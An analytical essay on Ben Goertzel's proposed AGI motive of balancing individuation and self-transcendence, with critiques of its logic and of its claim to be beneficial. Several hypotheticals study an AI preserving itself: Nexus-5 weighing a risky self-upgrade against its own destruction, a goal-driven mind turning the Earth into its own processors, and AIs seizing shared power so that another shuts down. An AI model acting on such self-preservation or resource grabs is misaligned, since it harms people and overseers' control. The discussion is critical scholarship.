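# Individuation and Self-Transcendence: Ben Goertzel's Goal for Beneficial AGI

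## The theory of open-ended intelligence behind the proposal

Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher, wants an advanced artificial mind to balance two drives, individuation and self-transcendence. He uses "individuation" to mean a system's maintenance of its existence, boundaries and identity, and "self-transcendence" to mean its growth into a form that its earlier versions could not have understood. Goertzel offers the pair as an alternative to a fixed utility function, which is an unchanging rule that gives every outcome a numerical score for the system to maximize.

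Goertzel helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), meaning a machine that can handle the full range of human intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones. He heads the AI project SingularityNET and is the main designer of OpenCog, an open-source framework for building AGI. The two drives are his interpretation of open-ended intelligence, a philosophical theory that David Weinbaum (also known as Weaver) and Viktoras Veitas developed at the Free University of Brussels. He still credited them by name in September 2026, in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*. He also sat on the committee that examined Veitas's doctoral thesis, *Synthetic Cognitive Development of decentralized self-organizing systems* (2019), which the SingularityNET Foundation helped fund.

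### Intelligence as skill at reaching given goals

Weinbaum and Veitas wrote against a definition of intelligence that many AGI researchers share. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected more than 70 definitions and distilled them into this one, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In the model behind it, an agent receives observations from an environment, chooses actions, and collects a reward that reflects how well it is doing at its goal. The more reward it can collect across many different environments, the more intelligent it is. Hutter's AIXI is the theoretical extreme of such an agent, and no real computer could run it in full. It assigns an initial weight to every environment that a computer could simulate, favoring simpler ones, then updates those weights on what it observes and picks the actions with the highest expected reward.

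Goertzel once held a similar view. In his first book, in 1993, he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve "complex goals in complex environments". Veitas recounts that in 2009 Goertzel refined this into a measure that also includes how efficiently a system uses its computing resources.

Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that defining intelligence this way assumes most of what needs explaining. The definition requires an existing boundary between agent and environment, but real agents acquire their boundaries gradually, as an organism does when it grows from a lump of identical cells. The definition excludes this growth, which may itself be intelligent.

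The agent must also already have goals. Setting a goal means posing a problem, and Weinbaum and Veitas think that general intelligence starts earlier, with the forming of problems. A goal is a perspective and therefore always partial, so giving the agent a universal goal that includes all the others would not help. Whatever the agent did for one part of that goal would damage another part.

Weinbaum and Veitas's remaining complaint is that the agent can learn about its environment but cannot remake it. In Legg and Hutter's model, the agent's actions affect what happens next, but the rule by which the environment responds is fixed. Weinbaum and Veitas have in mind cases where no such rule exists yet, such as when two agents meet knowing nothing of each other's goals, and those goals take shape as they interact.

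The objection about goals still holds, even though AI systems have become good at inferring unstated goals. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 places an agent in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, and the agent has to infer its goal. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it under the standard set-up, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. But the benchmark's designers chose the goals, so it doesn't test whether an agent can form its own.

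### Individuation in Simondon's sense

In *Synthetic Cognitive Development* (2014), Weinbaum and Veitas started from human cognitive development. They treated this long process as a key to where general competence comes from, and laid the groundwork for a model that extends it beyond humans. In *Open Ended Intelligence*, they build on the theory of individuation developed by Gilbert Simondon, a twentieth-century French philosopher.

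Simondon began with how individuals come into being, whereas philosophers in Aristotle's tradition begin with finished individuals that have stable properties and treat their formation as secondary. In his sense, individuation is the process by which individuals form and change. The Center Leo Apostel's *Open Ended Intelligence in the Light of Gilbert Simondon's Philosophy of Individuation* describes individuals as "merely temporary phases of stability" within this process. Goertzel uses the word more narrowly, for a system's upkeep of what it already is. This covers only the stable phase, and he assigns the rest of the process to self-transcendence.

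Weinbaum and Veitas illustrate the process with two people arguing. The two need to act together but see the situation differently, and this incompatibility starts it. Each wants to keep her own conviction and change the other's mind. As long as they keep talking without agreeing, their relation is metastable: it holds together for now, but it has unused potential for change, and nobody can be sure how it will change. One of them may suddenly see the other's point. Or they may find that they differ more deeply than they thought, and the argument may turn into a physical fight. If they settle something, they will both support it in later dealings, and the pair gains a kind of identity of its own. The points they have not settled remain, and may drive the next change or undo what they have agreed.

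In physics, a ball resting in a shallow dip is metastable if it could roll into a deeper one. Simondon's notion of metastability is wider because individuation can also change the landscape the ball moves over, including the number of variables that matter and the relations between them.

The mechanism has a name, transduction, and Weinbaum and Veitas write it as a chain:

S₁ → O₁ → S₂ → O₂ → S₃ → …

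Each S is a structure and each O is an operation that converts one structure into the next. A structure limits which operations can follow it, and an operation can turn that structure into only a limited number of new ones. Early in the chain the sequence may be close to random. Later some structures and operations recur, each narrowing the options for the other, and when the two sets have bound each other closely enough an individual has appeared. It may then consolidate or fall apart. Their most concrete example is a program that rewrites itself. The running code changes the data, but the code is itself stored as data, so the program also changes what it will do next. (In *Open-Ended Motivations*, Goertzel borrows the phrase "transductive chain" more loosely, for a series of whole systems in which each makes its successor with only a crude idea of what that successor will be like.)

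Boundaries form during this process. In any large network of interacting agents, some happen to affect one another more than they affect the rest. If agents that influence each other tend to do so more often in future, much as connections between neurons strengthen when the neurons fire together, these chance clusters become distinct. Some clusters reach what biologists and cognitive scientists of the "enactive" school call operational closure, in which every process in the system depends on other processes in it and supports others in turn, as in a living cell.

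Weinbaum and Veitas think individuation seldom ends there, even though a closed system works to stay as it is. A system has to stay closed, but it can pass through a series of different closures, C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on. Each shares most of its parts with the one before, so the system changes little from step to step but may end up radically different from how it began. They call this fluid identity and consider it the normal condition of most things. On this view, a strictly stable identity is a case of very slow drift.

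### Measuring a process

If intelligence is a process, a test score will not capture it. Weinbaum and Veitas propose instead a quantity that varies over time for a population P of interacting agents:

Int(P) = F( I(P), OC(P) )

The integration, I(P), measures how much the agents' states depend on one another. It is the sum of the agents' individual entropies (their uncertainty, in bits) minus the entropy of the whole population. The operational complexity, OC(P), is meant to capture how many distinct behaviours the whole can show. To compute it, one splits the population in two in every possible way, measures how much information each part carries about the other, averages over splits of the same size, and adds up the averages.

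Both terms are needed because intelligence, on this account, requires coordination, in which agents affect one another in a regular way without becoming copies of one another. When agents ignore each other entirely, no boundary forms, so there is no system to be intelligent. Agents in perfect lockstep do form a unit, but it is redundant, with hardly any inner states and nothing interesting to do.

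The formulas fit this idea, though not quite as Weinbaum and Veitas describe it. They write that fully independent agents have the highest operational complexity. Their own formula gives such agents zero, because neither half of the population carries any information about the other. Four agents with two equally likely states each are enough to check this:

| Arrangement of the four agents | Integration I(P), bits | Operational complexity OC(P), bits |
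|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0 | 0 |
| Two matched pairs, independent of each other | 2 | 2.33 |
| All four in lockstep | 3 | 2 |

So the second term already peaks between the extremes, which helps their conclusion but makes their explanation of it harder to follow. A larger gap is that they never specify F, so nobody can use the formula to say which of two systems is more intelligent. They present the formula as conceptual. They also concede that it measures only the statistics of the signals, not what the signals mean to the agents, which matters a good deal when the agents are people.

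### Where values come from

In the goal-based picture, a reward signal supplies value before the agent does anything intelligent. Enactive theorists such as Ezequiel Di Paolo reject this and hold that a living system generates its own values. But they still treat the system's continued identity as a basic value, because they think making sense of the world fundamentally means judging whether an event helps or harms that identity.

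Weinbaum and Veitas reject this too. If individuals are products of individuation, then sense-making starts before there is any identity to preserve, so its purpose cannot be to preserve identity. Sense-making involves breaking things up as much as holding them together. For example, a scientist who gives up an old theory for a better one dismantles something that worked. Weinbaum even calls open-ended intelligence "neither purposeful or predictive but rather experimental and productive" in the abstract of his doctoral thesis.

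Values come out of the process. Weinbaum and Veitas's example is the price of a good in a large market. Buyers and sellers haggle in many places and at first reach quite different prices. As news of the deals spreads, the differences shrink, and a fairly stable price emerges that nobody set. Once a value has stabilised, it can guide behaviour, as body temperature does in an animal that regulates it. For Weinbaum and Veitas, identity is only a set of variables that a system keeps within certain ranges, so values and identity define each other and appear together.

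The market example gives Weinbaum and Veitas only limited support, because buyers and sellers already want things before they trade. The price is a new shared value made out of older private ones, not a value that arose where there were none. Natural selection, which they call the most significant example of their kind of intelligence, is better support because no goal guides it, yet it has produced animals that have goals. It also shows the risk that an open-ended process may produce values no one would have chosen. Weinbaum and Veitas write that open-ended intelligence seems "inherently unpredictable as to its final products" and therefore hard to harness, and they leave open whether anyone can guide it.

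### What Goertzel took from the theory

Goertzel took up these ideas within months. In *Superintelligence*, an essay on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) contrasts open-ended intelligence with the habit of treating every advanced mind as a reward maximiser.

Goertzel begins with human goals, which he describes as ideas that people hold in mind or that others hold up to them. These goals shift constantly and have only limited influence on what people do. Economists have struggled for decades to fit utility functions to human behaviour even in economics, where the fit should be best, and Goertzel sees no prospect of doing it for art, science or romance. He grants that one could perhaps write down some utility function for anything a finite system does, but he compares this to adding Ptolemaic epicycles, the circles upon circles that ancient astronomers used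 to make their model match the planets. With enough circles, the model can fit almost any motion without explaining much about what causes it. In *Open-Ended Motivations* he adds that an observer looking back at an open-ended mind can often name a goal that it was in effect pursuing, but generally cannot say in advance what it will seem to pursue after it has transformed itself.

Goertzel also argues that as children develop, they learn facts and skills and also become interested in fundamentally different things. He concludes that a machine that keeps maximising its original goals, whatever happens, will never develop. Weinbaum made a similar point to him in conversation, saying that competence and goal "co-evolve and co-determine each other".

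The epicycle argument is a good reason to doubt that utility functions explain human beings. It has much less force against a machine whose engineers built a utility function into it, because there the function is part of the mechanism. The argument from development is close to being true by definition. If developing means coming to care about new things, then a mind with fixed goals cannot develop, but it does not follow that such a mind would be less capable. It might master every science in the service of its original goal. Goertzel supports the stronger claim, that fixed goals limit capability, with analogies to children and evolution but no experiments.

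Goertzel's own system, OpenCog, is an awkward example for this theory. He concedes that it is explicitly built to pursue formally stated goals and is "far more goal-driven than any human being". When he is building software, he still uses his 1993 definition and thinks about complex goals in complex environments. But he argues that in a real OpenCog system, running in a complicated world, the formal goals guide what happens without fully determining it. Other activity goes on alongside and can influence how the system redefines its own goals. He calls the goals that programmers supply "scaffolding", useful for getting a mind from its early stages to its later ones, and expects a superintelligent system to leave them behind.

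Goertzel later explained that OpenCog can store its reward function in the same way as its other knowledge, so it can revise that function by the same reasoning it applies to the rest. In 2015 he had not yet named a lasting motive to guide such revisions, beyond suggesting that designers should aim for systems that are "intrinsically cooperative".

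## The two drives and the contradiction between them

Goertzel named such a motive six years later, in *Open-Ended Motivations*. The essay dates from 13 August 2021, when Goertzel (2021), in *AGI discussion group, Aug 13 7:30AM Pacific*, told the OpenCog mailing list that it was "posted just now". It deals with what should guide a mind that can revise its own reward function. One possible answer is that nothing should, and that motives could simply form and dissolve as the system runs. Goertzel thinks there is more to it than that, and proposes a goal he labels G0:

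G0: Maintain individuation, and self-transcend.

Individuation means keeping the system's identity intact with limited resources and in conditions it cannot predict. For self-transcendence, Goertzel adds that the new system should be broader than the old one and encompass it. A mind that erased itself and left an unrelated but smarter program in its place would therefore not satisfy G0, even though it would have changed radically.

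Goertzel compares the two drives to Hegel's Being and Becoming, and thinks each threatens the other. Stability can close off the possibilities a system needs to grow. Growth removes the obvious guarantee that the system will go on existing, because a mind that rewrites its own core may not survive.

But the two drives also depend on each other. Goertzel thinks radical change often goes best when the individual has already become complex enough to drive it. He pictures a mind as a network of patterns and processes in which habits add connections. In a random network, one large connected cluster appears suddenly once the nodes average more than one connection each. He expects a mind's capacity for radical change to jump similarly once its individuation is strong enough. That change then leads to a new individual with its own habits. The jump in random networks is a mathematical theorem, but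 applying it to minds is only an analogy, and Goertzel offers no measurements to support it.

The balance can fail in favour of either drive. In what Goertzel calls attachment, a system keeps repeating close variations on a minor pattern, even when this gets in the way of larger and more interesting ones. A mind's model of itself can cause this if it turns from a tool for the whole mind into a semi-independent system that preserves itself at the whole mind's expense. Goertzel also blames learning from pain, because an agent that can lose what it has gained will cling to it. That explanation depends on human-like biases, some of which he mentions. If an agent simply adds up its rewards over a fixed number of steps, subtracting the same amount from every reward changes none of its choices, even if this turns every pleasure into a pain.

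The opposite failure is dissolution, in which the system lets go of its characteristic patterns, opens itself to larger systems and stops being an individual. Yet Goertzel also writes that a society of separate agents could merge into a single "Borg mind" in an open-endedly intelligent way. This might be self-transcendence for the society, but it looks a lot like dissolution for its members. So whether the merger satisfies G0 depends on which system one applies G0 to.

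### How much of the pair is Weinbaum's

Goertzel has credited both drives to Weinbaum. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023), a paper on the rebuilt version of OpenCog, reproduces a talk in which Goertzel attributes to Weinbaum the view that intelligent systems maintain their existence "with a boundary around them" while striving to become something beyond themselves. He was more careful in 2021, when he wrote that the definition was in his own wording and that "self-transcendence" was how he liked to think of what Weinbaum calls transduction.

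Neither the 2015 paper by Weinbaum and Veitas nor the abstract of Weinbaum's thesis contains the term "self-transcendence". In the paper, transduction is the mechanism of individuation, not a counterpart to it. Goertzel's use of "individuation" is close to what Weinbaum and Veitas describe as the end of individuation in Simondon's sense. They write that once a system's own continuity becomes its guiding concern, it will tend to resist further change and use up its potential to change.

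Goertzel also turned a process into a motive. Weinbaum's open-ended intelligence has no purpose, whereas G0 is a goal for a system to pursue. Even if minds develop the way Weinbaum describes, it does not follow that a mind should aim to develop that way.

The idea of a balance does have a source in Weinbaum and Veitas. They place fluid identities, which change gradually while holding together, on a borderline where coordinated and chance interactions are about equally common, and they suggest that intelligence expands there. Goertzel seems to have taken from them the picture of a mind that holds together while it changes, and to have added the two drives and the goal himself.

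### Why Goertzel calls the goal self-contradictory

Goertzel's example is the statement "future me is the same as past me", which he thinks is both true and false of anyone who is really growing. It is true of a woman of forty because she still has her memories from age ten, and false because she now cares about things she could not have understood then. Goertzel thinks a system with G0 is working towards this condition, and he calls the goal "paraconsistent, paradoxical, self-contradictory".

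In ordinary logic a single contradiction is a disaster, because anything at all follows from it. As Goertzel explains in *Paraconsistent Interzones*, a companion post, a reasoner who both loves and hates his girlfriend could go on to prove that chickens are made of mud. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that P is true and also false.
2. Since P is true, "P or Q" is true, whatever Q may be.
3. Since P is false and "P or Q" is true, Q must be true.

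A paraconsistent logic allows a statement to be both true and false without every other statement following from it. Such a logic can block the third step. If P is both true and false, "P or Q" may be true because of P alone, so the fact that P is false is no reason to believe Q.

Goertzel had already adapted this kind of logic for AI in *Paraconsistent Foundations for Probabilistic Reasoning, Programming and Concept Formation* (2020). In the simplest version, each statement gets one number for the evidence in its favour and another for the evidence against it, both between 0 and 1. A plainly true statement has the value (1, 0) and a plainly false one has (0, 1). A statement with no evidence either way has (0, 0), and one that is both true and false has (1, 1). Statements can also have values in between, such as (0.7, 0.8).

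Goertzel wants such values in a motivational system because averaging loses information. Suppose an action has an even chance of gaining 10 points or losing 10. Its expected reward is zero, the same as for doing nothing, so an agent that keeps only the average cannot tell the gamble from inaction. He would have the agent remember both the scenarios where it gains and those where it loses. Thinking about them might lead it to redefine the action, or to separate kinds of reward that it had lumped together.

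He also derives a pattern over time, from two implications:

strong individual → radical transformation

radical transformation → not a strong individual (truth value 0.5)

Goertzel takes the method from *Laws of Form*, a book by the logician George Spencer-Brown. The equation X = not-X has no stable solution in ordinary logic, but computing each value of X from the previous one gives the series true, false, true, false. Goertzel treats his two implications the same way and gets a mind that alternates between being strongly individuated, when it is not transforming itself, and weakly individuated, when it is. On a finer time scale, he expects long stretches of gradual change with sudden jumps between them.

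This derivation is incomplete because its two implications take a mind from strong to weak but not back. A mind that transformed itself once and stayed weak forever would satisfy both. Goertzel says elsewhere in the essay that habits help to build an individual strong enough for radical change. That may well be right, but it is a claim about psychology and does not follow from the paradox. Also, if the value of 0.5 is a probability, then half of all transformations leave the individual strong, and the regular alternation is only one of many possible histories.

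### Whether a contradiction is needed

The woman of forty shares the girl's memories but has different interests. We can call her both the same as the girl and different from her without contradiction, as long as we say whether we are comparing memories or interests.

Treating identity as a matter of degree also avoids the contradiction. Suppose that a mind keeps a random 95% of its features at each step and replaces the rest. After one step it is nearly the same mind, but after a hundred it has only about 0.6% of the features it started with. "The same as one step ago" is close to true and "the same as at the start" is close to false, so no statement has to be both true and false. Weinbaum and Veitas object to the Aristotelian rule that an individual cannot both have and lack a property, on the grounds that it makes identity look more definite than it is. But their own account of fluid identity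 describes this kind of gradual change.

In *Open-Ended Motivations*, Goertzel defines the distance between two contents of a mind as the smallest number of mental operations that would turn one into the other. He uses this measure to argue that a mind that thinks fast but remembers little is likely to experience breaks in its identity, because it forgets the steps that led from its old self to its new one. A mind with plenty of memory for its speed is more likely to experience itself as continuous. This argument explains how growth threatens identity better than the paradox does, and it needs only distances and memory.

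The alternation over time isn't a contradiction either, just as a door can be open in the morning and shut at night. It seems contradictory only if the times are left out. If both implications held completely and at the same moment, ordinary logic would imply that there are no strong individuals. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026) later treats the same two drives as a trade-off rather than a contradiction, with each pulling an agent's settings in an opposing direction.

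Goertzel's own mathematics also weakens the case. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), he shows that the paired values are a rescaling of the probability and confidence values OpenCog already used. For example, ten pieces of evidence for a statement and six against give a probability of 0.625. The confidence reflects how much evidence there was, so one can recover the ten and the six from these two numbers, and the pairs add no information. Goertzel acknowledges in *Open-Ended Motivations* that "in a sense there is no change required" to implement his suggestion. He expects the pairs to affect which inferences a system tries first, but he left that to future experiments.

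A mind may still have reason to keep contradictions. It needs a list of respects to compare two selves respect by respect, and a mind about to transform itself does not know which ones its successor will care about. In the meantime, it may have to hold conflicting judgements without discarding either or letting the conflict spoil the rest of its reasoning. Paraconsistent logic is suited to that. But then the contradiction comes from the mind's incomplete knowledge rather than from the goal. One could restate G0 as "change as much as possible while keeping enough continuity at each step", which is hard to satisfy but consistent. Someone would have to decide how much continuity is enough, whether or not the goal is called paradoxical.

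### The "non-dual" framework

Goertzel later developed the idea further in a post, *Evolving Deeply Ethical and Joyously Conscious AGI systems*. It probably dates from early 2026, since he mentions working on it over the recent holiday break and it is missing from a copy of the archive of his newsletter, *Eurykosmotron*, that ends in October 2025. He asks how a mind can accept reality as fundamentally all right and still work hard to reduce suffering, a puzzle familiar to people who meditate. His answer is "non-dual motivation", the capacity to sustain motives that seem to contradict each other without collapsing into one extreme.

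This adds a second axis, running from acceptance (calm about how things turn out) to compassion (active effort to improve them). Together the two axes give four perspectives, which Goertzel likens to voices in an internal council:

| | Acceptance | Compassion |
|---|---|---|
| Individuation | Keeps boundaries, respects autonomy, reacts less | Uses its competence to solve problems |
| Self-transcendence | Looks at larger patterns, holds outcomes lightly | Cares across boundaries, advocates without coercing |

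The meaning of self-transcendence has changed here. The first axis now concerns how tightly a system's identity is tied to a model of itself as an individual, rather than spread over "a broader field". In 2021 self-transcendence meant growth over time, and opening up to larger systems was part of how the balance failed. Goertzel keeps the older meaning in other parts of the post, but a system can have one kind of self-transcendence without the other. For example, a monk might feel at one with the world for decades without changing much, and a program might upgrade itself repeatedly while caring only about itself.

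A reader commenting on the post raises another problem, that the ends of the axes are not mutually exclusive. This seems right. On an axis, more of one means less of the other, but Goertzel wants minds that are strong in both.

Each perspective gives a proposed action two values, one for and one against, and Goertzel now calls this pair a p-bit. In one of his two test cases, Carl has decided to undergo radical cognitive enhancement. His husband David does not want to enhance but does not want to lose Carl, and an AI companion called Aria is helping David think it through. Carl points out that almost nobody who enhances reports regretting it. This lack of regret and the marriage count in favour, while David's values and his doubts about remaining the same person count against, so "David should enhance" scores high both for and against. The lack of regret is weaker evidence than it looks, because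 enhancement may change the standards by which people judge it.

To choose between actions, the framework converts the pairs into complex numbers, which can be pictured as arrows with a length and a direction. Judgements that agree reinforce each other, like arrows pointing the same way, and judgements that conflict cancel out. Goertzel calls the degree of agreement resonance, and the system should prefer actions with high resonance. This is a little awkward for him, since he objected to expected reward because evidence for and against cancels, and in his framework it still cancels, one stage later. But the system keeps the original pairs, so it can detect that there was a conflict.

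Goertzel finds support for resonance in Jeffery Martin's research on people who report lasting well-being and a much reduced sense of self. Some of them report no sense of agency at all but still hold demanding jobs. Goertzel thinks a mind can act without a central decision-maker when its parts agree closely enough. He has a toy simulation of shifts between such states, and describes his simulations as existence proofs. Even if he is right about these people, his explanation doesn't cover dilemmas, where the parts of the mind disagree.

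In his other test case, Nexus-5, an AI that guides the global economy, faces a dilemma of this kind. It can upgrade its intelligence now, with a 2% risk of destabilising itself, or wait indefinitely, with a comparable risk that terrorists destroy it. It cannot upgrade in stages. If the upgrade works, terrorists will be much easier to detect.

A simple calculation can help Nexus-5 choose, but the result depends on whether the 2% risk of waiting is a total or a yearly figure, which Goertzel's description doesn't specify. If it is a total, waiting is slightly safer, because upgrading has its own 2% risk and would still leave some risk from terrorists. If it is yearly, the risk over ten years is about 18% for waiting and about 4% for upgrading, assuming that the upgrade cuts the yearly risk from terrorists to a tenth.

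The four perspectives do not obviously do better. Individuation gives no clear answer, since both options threaten the system's survival and even a successful upgrade may produce something the present Nexus-5 would not recognise as itself. Self-transcendence seems to favour upgrading. Compassion could favour either option, depending on whether an attack or a botched upgrade would hurt more people, and acceptance is compatible with both. Without numbers for how strongly each perspective favours each option, resonance does not determine a choice. Goertzel grants that a genuine dilemma may have no option with high resonance, and that the system must act anyway.

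OpenCog does have a rule that would force a decision. The "Rule of Choice", which Goertzel describes in *Paraconsistent Interzones*, handles conflicting evidence by dropping the weaker side, so ten items for and six against become ten for and none against. Ten for and nine against give the same result, while nine for and ten against become none for and ten against. In a near tie, a single piece of evidence could decide whether Nexus-5 rewrites itself, and the system would then carry on as if no evidence had supported the other option.

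## Whether such a mind would be good for others

G0 directs a system to keep itself going and to outgrow itself, without mentioning anyone else. Goertzel still expects such minds to treat others better than reward maximisers would, and his oldest argument for this is about paperclips.

### The paperclip maximiser

The paperclip maximiser is a hypothetical superintelligent machine whose only goal is to turn everything into paperclips. It is not hostile to people, but their bodies contain atoms it could use. Goertzel attributes the thought experiment to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Bostrom also uses it in *Superintelligence*.

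In *Open-Ended Motivations*, Goertzel argues that no open-ended intelligence would cover the universe with paperclips. Doing so would use up the system itself, which is the opposite of individuation. It also wouldn't be self-transcendence, because nothing broader would replace the old system. He grants that someone might still build such a machine, but he would call it "a rogue physical process analogous to an atom bomb" and not a general intelligence.

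This concession gives up most of the argument, because a machine that can outplan people and design weapons is dangerous whatever we call it. Only a narrower claim remains, that a mind which really had G0 would not choose to end up as paperclips.

Even that argument offers little reassurance to anyone else, because it rules out only plans in which the machine destroys itself. A mind that turned the Earth into memory and processors for itself would keep its identity and become something broader, which would satisfy both halves of G0.

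Goertzel has a better argument, about likelihood. In 2012 he debated a similar machine, a Mickey Mouse maximiser, with Luke Muehlhauser of Yudkowsky's institute. He recalled in 2015 that he had found it very unlikely that a complex part of the universe would organise itself into a vast intelligence with such a stupid goal. In 2021 he added that, in a fast-changing world, open-ended systems would have an evolutionary advantage over the narrower systems that companies and governments build. If both claims are right, paperclip maximisers will be rare and will tend to lose to open-ended systems. The first claim depends on how closely intelligence and goals are connected.

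### Can a brilliant mind have a terrible goal?

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a mind's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants, so a brilliant mind could have nearly any goal and so could a dim one. Goertzel objects mainly to "in principle", because something can be possible in principle and still be too unlikely to worry about. Thermodynamics, for example, allows your head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken. He also doubts that minds can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, and suspects that some kinds of mind would be very bad at pursuing some kinds of goal.

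He defended this position in 2026 on Doom Debates, a podcast whose host, Liron Shapira, thinks superintelligence is likely to go badly. In the debate, which appears as Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel called the orthogonality thesis "very dishonest and misleading". Shapira then separated three claims:

1. At least one possible AI is extremely intelligent and has repugnant values.
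2. Such AIs are common among all possible AIs.
3. People will actually build one.

Goertzel thought the first was probably true, was less sure about the second, and agreed that the third is the one to care about. So he accepts the thesis as Bostrom worded it but disputes how much it matters.

On the third claim, Goertzel mainly argues that people will build AI out of their own culture and then raise it, much as he raised his children, rather than pick it at random from the space of possible minds. His essay *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025), a reply to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds some evidence that intelligence and values go together in practice. Mammals are generally more intelligent than reptiles and also more compassionate, and humans extend their compassion further than most other mammals do. He also points to language models,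 whose behaviour developers can influence through training.

The evidence from mammals is weak. Mammals nurse their young, so evolution would have favored caring in them even if they were not very clever. Octopuses are clever but mostly live alone. An AI has no mammalian ancestry, although it may pick up some of the effects of ours from human writing. The evidence from language models may even count against Goertzel. If training can give a model kind values, similar training can presumably give cruel values to an equally capable one, which is roughly what the orthogonality thesis would lead us to expect.

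Goertzel also accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of treating beneficial AGI as impossible, but their book's thesis, which Ethics Unwrapped quotes in *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die*, is about a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques". A reader made this point in a comment on his post. Goertzel thinks language models lack the architecture for human-level AGI, so the two sides agree more than the title of his post suggests. They would still have to settle whether his own design, which combines neural networks with logical reasoning, is remotely like current techniques.

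Goertzel made his most important concession in the debate with Shapira. He said that a superintelligence might well become compassionate even if it started out "kind of nasty", but that he had tried and failed to convince himself of this. He does believe he can show that a suitably designed mind which is already compassionate will probably stay that way, so he would make compassion one of its top-level goals from the start.

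Goertzel thinks a mind's starting values matter very much. They would hardly matter if balancing individuation and self-transcendence reliably made a mind kind, so his view suggests that these two drives are not enough and that concern for others has to come from somewhere else.

### A goal for all systems

In *Open-Ended Motivations* that concern comes from a second goal, which Goertzel places beside the first:

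G1: Enable G0 for all systems.

Goertzel does not derive G1 from G0, nor does G1 follow from it. An empire, for example, can conquer its neighbours and thereby both preserve itself and grow into something its founders would not have understood.

The scope of "all systems" is also unclear. In Goertzel's account, a system is whatever an observer distinguishes from its surroundings, so the term includes societies, people and the subpersonalities inside a person. It also includes tumours. A tumour maintains itself and changes as it spreads, but a doctor cannot enable G0 for both the tumour and the patient. We could solve this by giving more weight to conscious or more complex systems, but G1 contains no weights, and whoever supplies them will make most of the moral decisions.

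The human species is another awkward case. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* (2026), Goertzel discusses Dan Faggella's idea that the best outcome of AGI would be a "worthy successor" to humanity. A successor that was broader than humanity and encompassed it might look like self-transcendence for the species. Goertzel accepts that species rise and fall, but as a father and grandfather he would very much like ours to continue. He would not call it a catastrophe if people chose over generations to upload themselves into a digital world, but he would if something forced the change on them. Consent is a sensible place to draw the line, though neither G0 nor G1 mentions it.

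Even two systems that clearly count can have conflicting needs. Suppose two AIs, A and B, share a supply of 100 units of power. Each needs 40 units to keep running and 70 while it rebuilds itself into something greater. Both can survive on an even split. But if A rebuilds itself, only 30 units are left and B shuts down, so enabling A's self-transcendence ends B's individuation.

Goertzel has a test for cooperation that one might apply here. In a cooperative group, as he defines it, every agent is strongly inclined, if only implicitly, to keep to the Pareto frontier, where the parties that count are the individual agents and also the group as a whole. An arrangement is on the Pareto frontier if nobody could gain from any change to it without somebody else losing. If A and B both prefer rebuilding to merely surviving, and surviving to shutting down, the options look like this:

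| Arrangement | A | B | On the Pareto frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | Survives | Survives | Yes |
| A takes 70 units | Rebuilds itself | Shuts down | Yes |
| B takes 70 units | Shuts down | Rebuilds itself | Yes |
| A fight destroys the supply | Shuts down | Shuts down | No |

The test rules out only the fight. Counting the group as a third party doesn't rule out any others, because any move between the first three arrangements leaves either A or B worse off. Staying on the frontier prevents waste, but it allows one agent to take nearly everything.

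Cooperation can sometimes add a better option. If B is software that can be safely paused, stored and restarted, and A needs less power again once it has finished, they can take turns rebuilding themselves. All four arrangements in the table are then off the frontier, because taking turns is at least as good for both AIs and better for at least one. This would not work if B were a town full of people, who can't be paused.

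Goertzel thinks advanced minds will usually find such options. He told Shapira that agents who share ideas freely can solve more hard problems than agents who compete and hide things. He expects superintelligences to form a "mindplex", more unified than a human society but less so than a single mind.

This is a good reason for agents to cooperate when each has something the others need, but a weaker one for a superintelligence to cooperate with people. Horses could still pull ploughs after the tractor arrived, but on most farms they were no longer worth the cost of feeding. Goertzel also accepts that a mindplex could be malevolent. When Shapira asked whether selfish, power-seeking AIs would behave better once they were combined into a mindplex, Goertzel agreed that his optimism depends on the individual AIs caring about sentient life.

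Shapira compared the problem of scarce resources to a shared game board, where one player's success can mean another's failure. Goertzel called this "a very childish and irrelevant way to look at the universe". He doubts that a superintelligence will care about achieving goals or accumulating resources. He said he could beat his five-year-old daughter and her friends at every game on the playground, but that this does not sum up what he has achieved in life.

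The comparison leaves out that he loves his daughter and does not need the playground for anything else. Builders can destroy an ants' nest by pouring concrete over it without competing with the ants. In 2015 Goertzel used ants to argue, more cautiously, that we can't predict what a much more advanced AGI would do to us, just as ants can't predict whether human settlers will destroy their colony.

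### The universe, and joy, growth and choice

Goertzel also suggests that the universe may favour G1. If it tends towards the spread of open-ended intelligences, he writes, that tendency would act as an "immune system" against paperclip maximisers. He sees hints of such a tendency in the work of the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who thought that chance keeps producing new things and that things tend to form habits. Goertzel matches the first idea to self-transcendence and the second to individuation.

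At most this would show that the universe keeps producing things that persist and change. Natural selection has done that for billions of years while most species went extinct, and Goertzel himself calls it "extremely cruel and wasteful". An immune system protects the body by killing some of its cells, and a universe that favoured open-ended minds in general might likewise harm particular ones.

Competition is a reason to expect the opposite tendency. *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* argues that power wins competitions and that power is not the same as goodness, so each time an agent gives up some goodness for more power, it may become more likely to win. The talk presents this as a rough, abstract worry, but it needs fewer assumptions than a cosmic tendency towards G1.

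Goertzel's remaining support comes from linking the two drives to joy, growth and choice, three values he has promoted for years. He presented an early version of these values as "Voluntary Joyous Growth" in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (Goertzel, 2004). In 2021 he argued that self-transcendence implies growth and that individuation generally brings joy and choice, since he understands joy as increasing unity and choice as being a source of causes.

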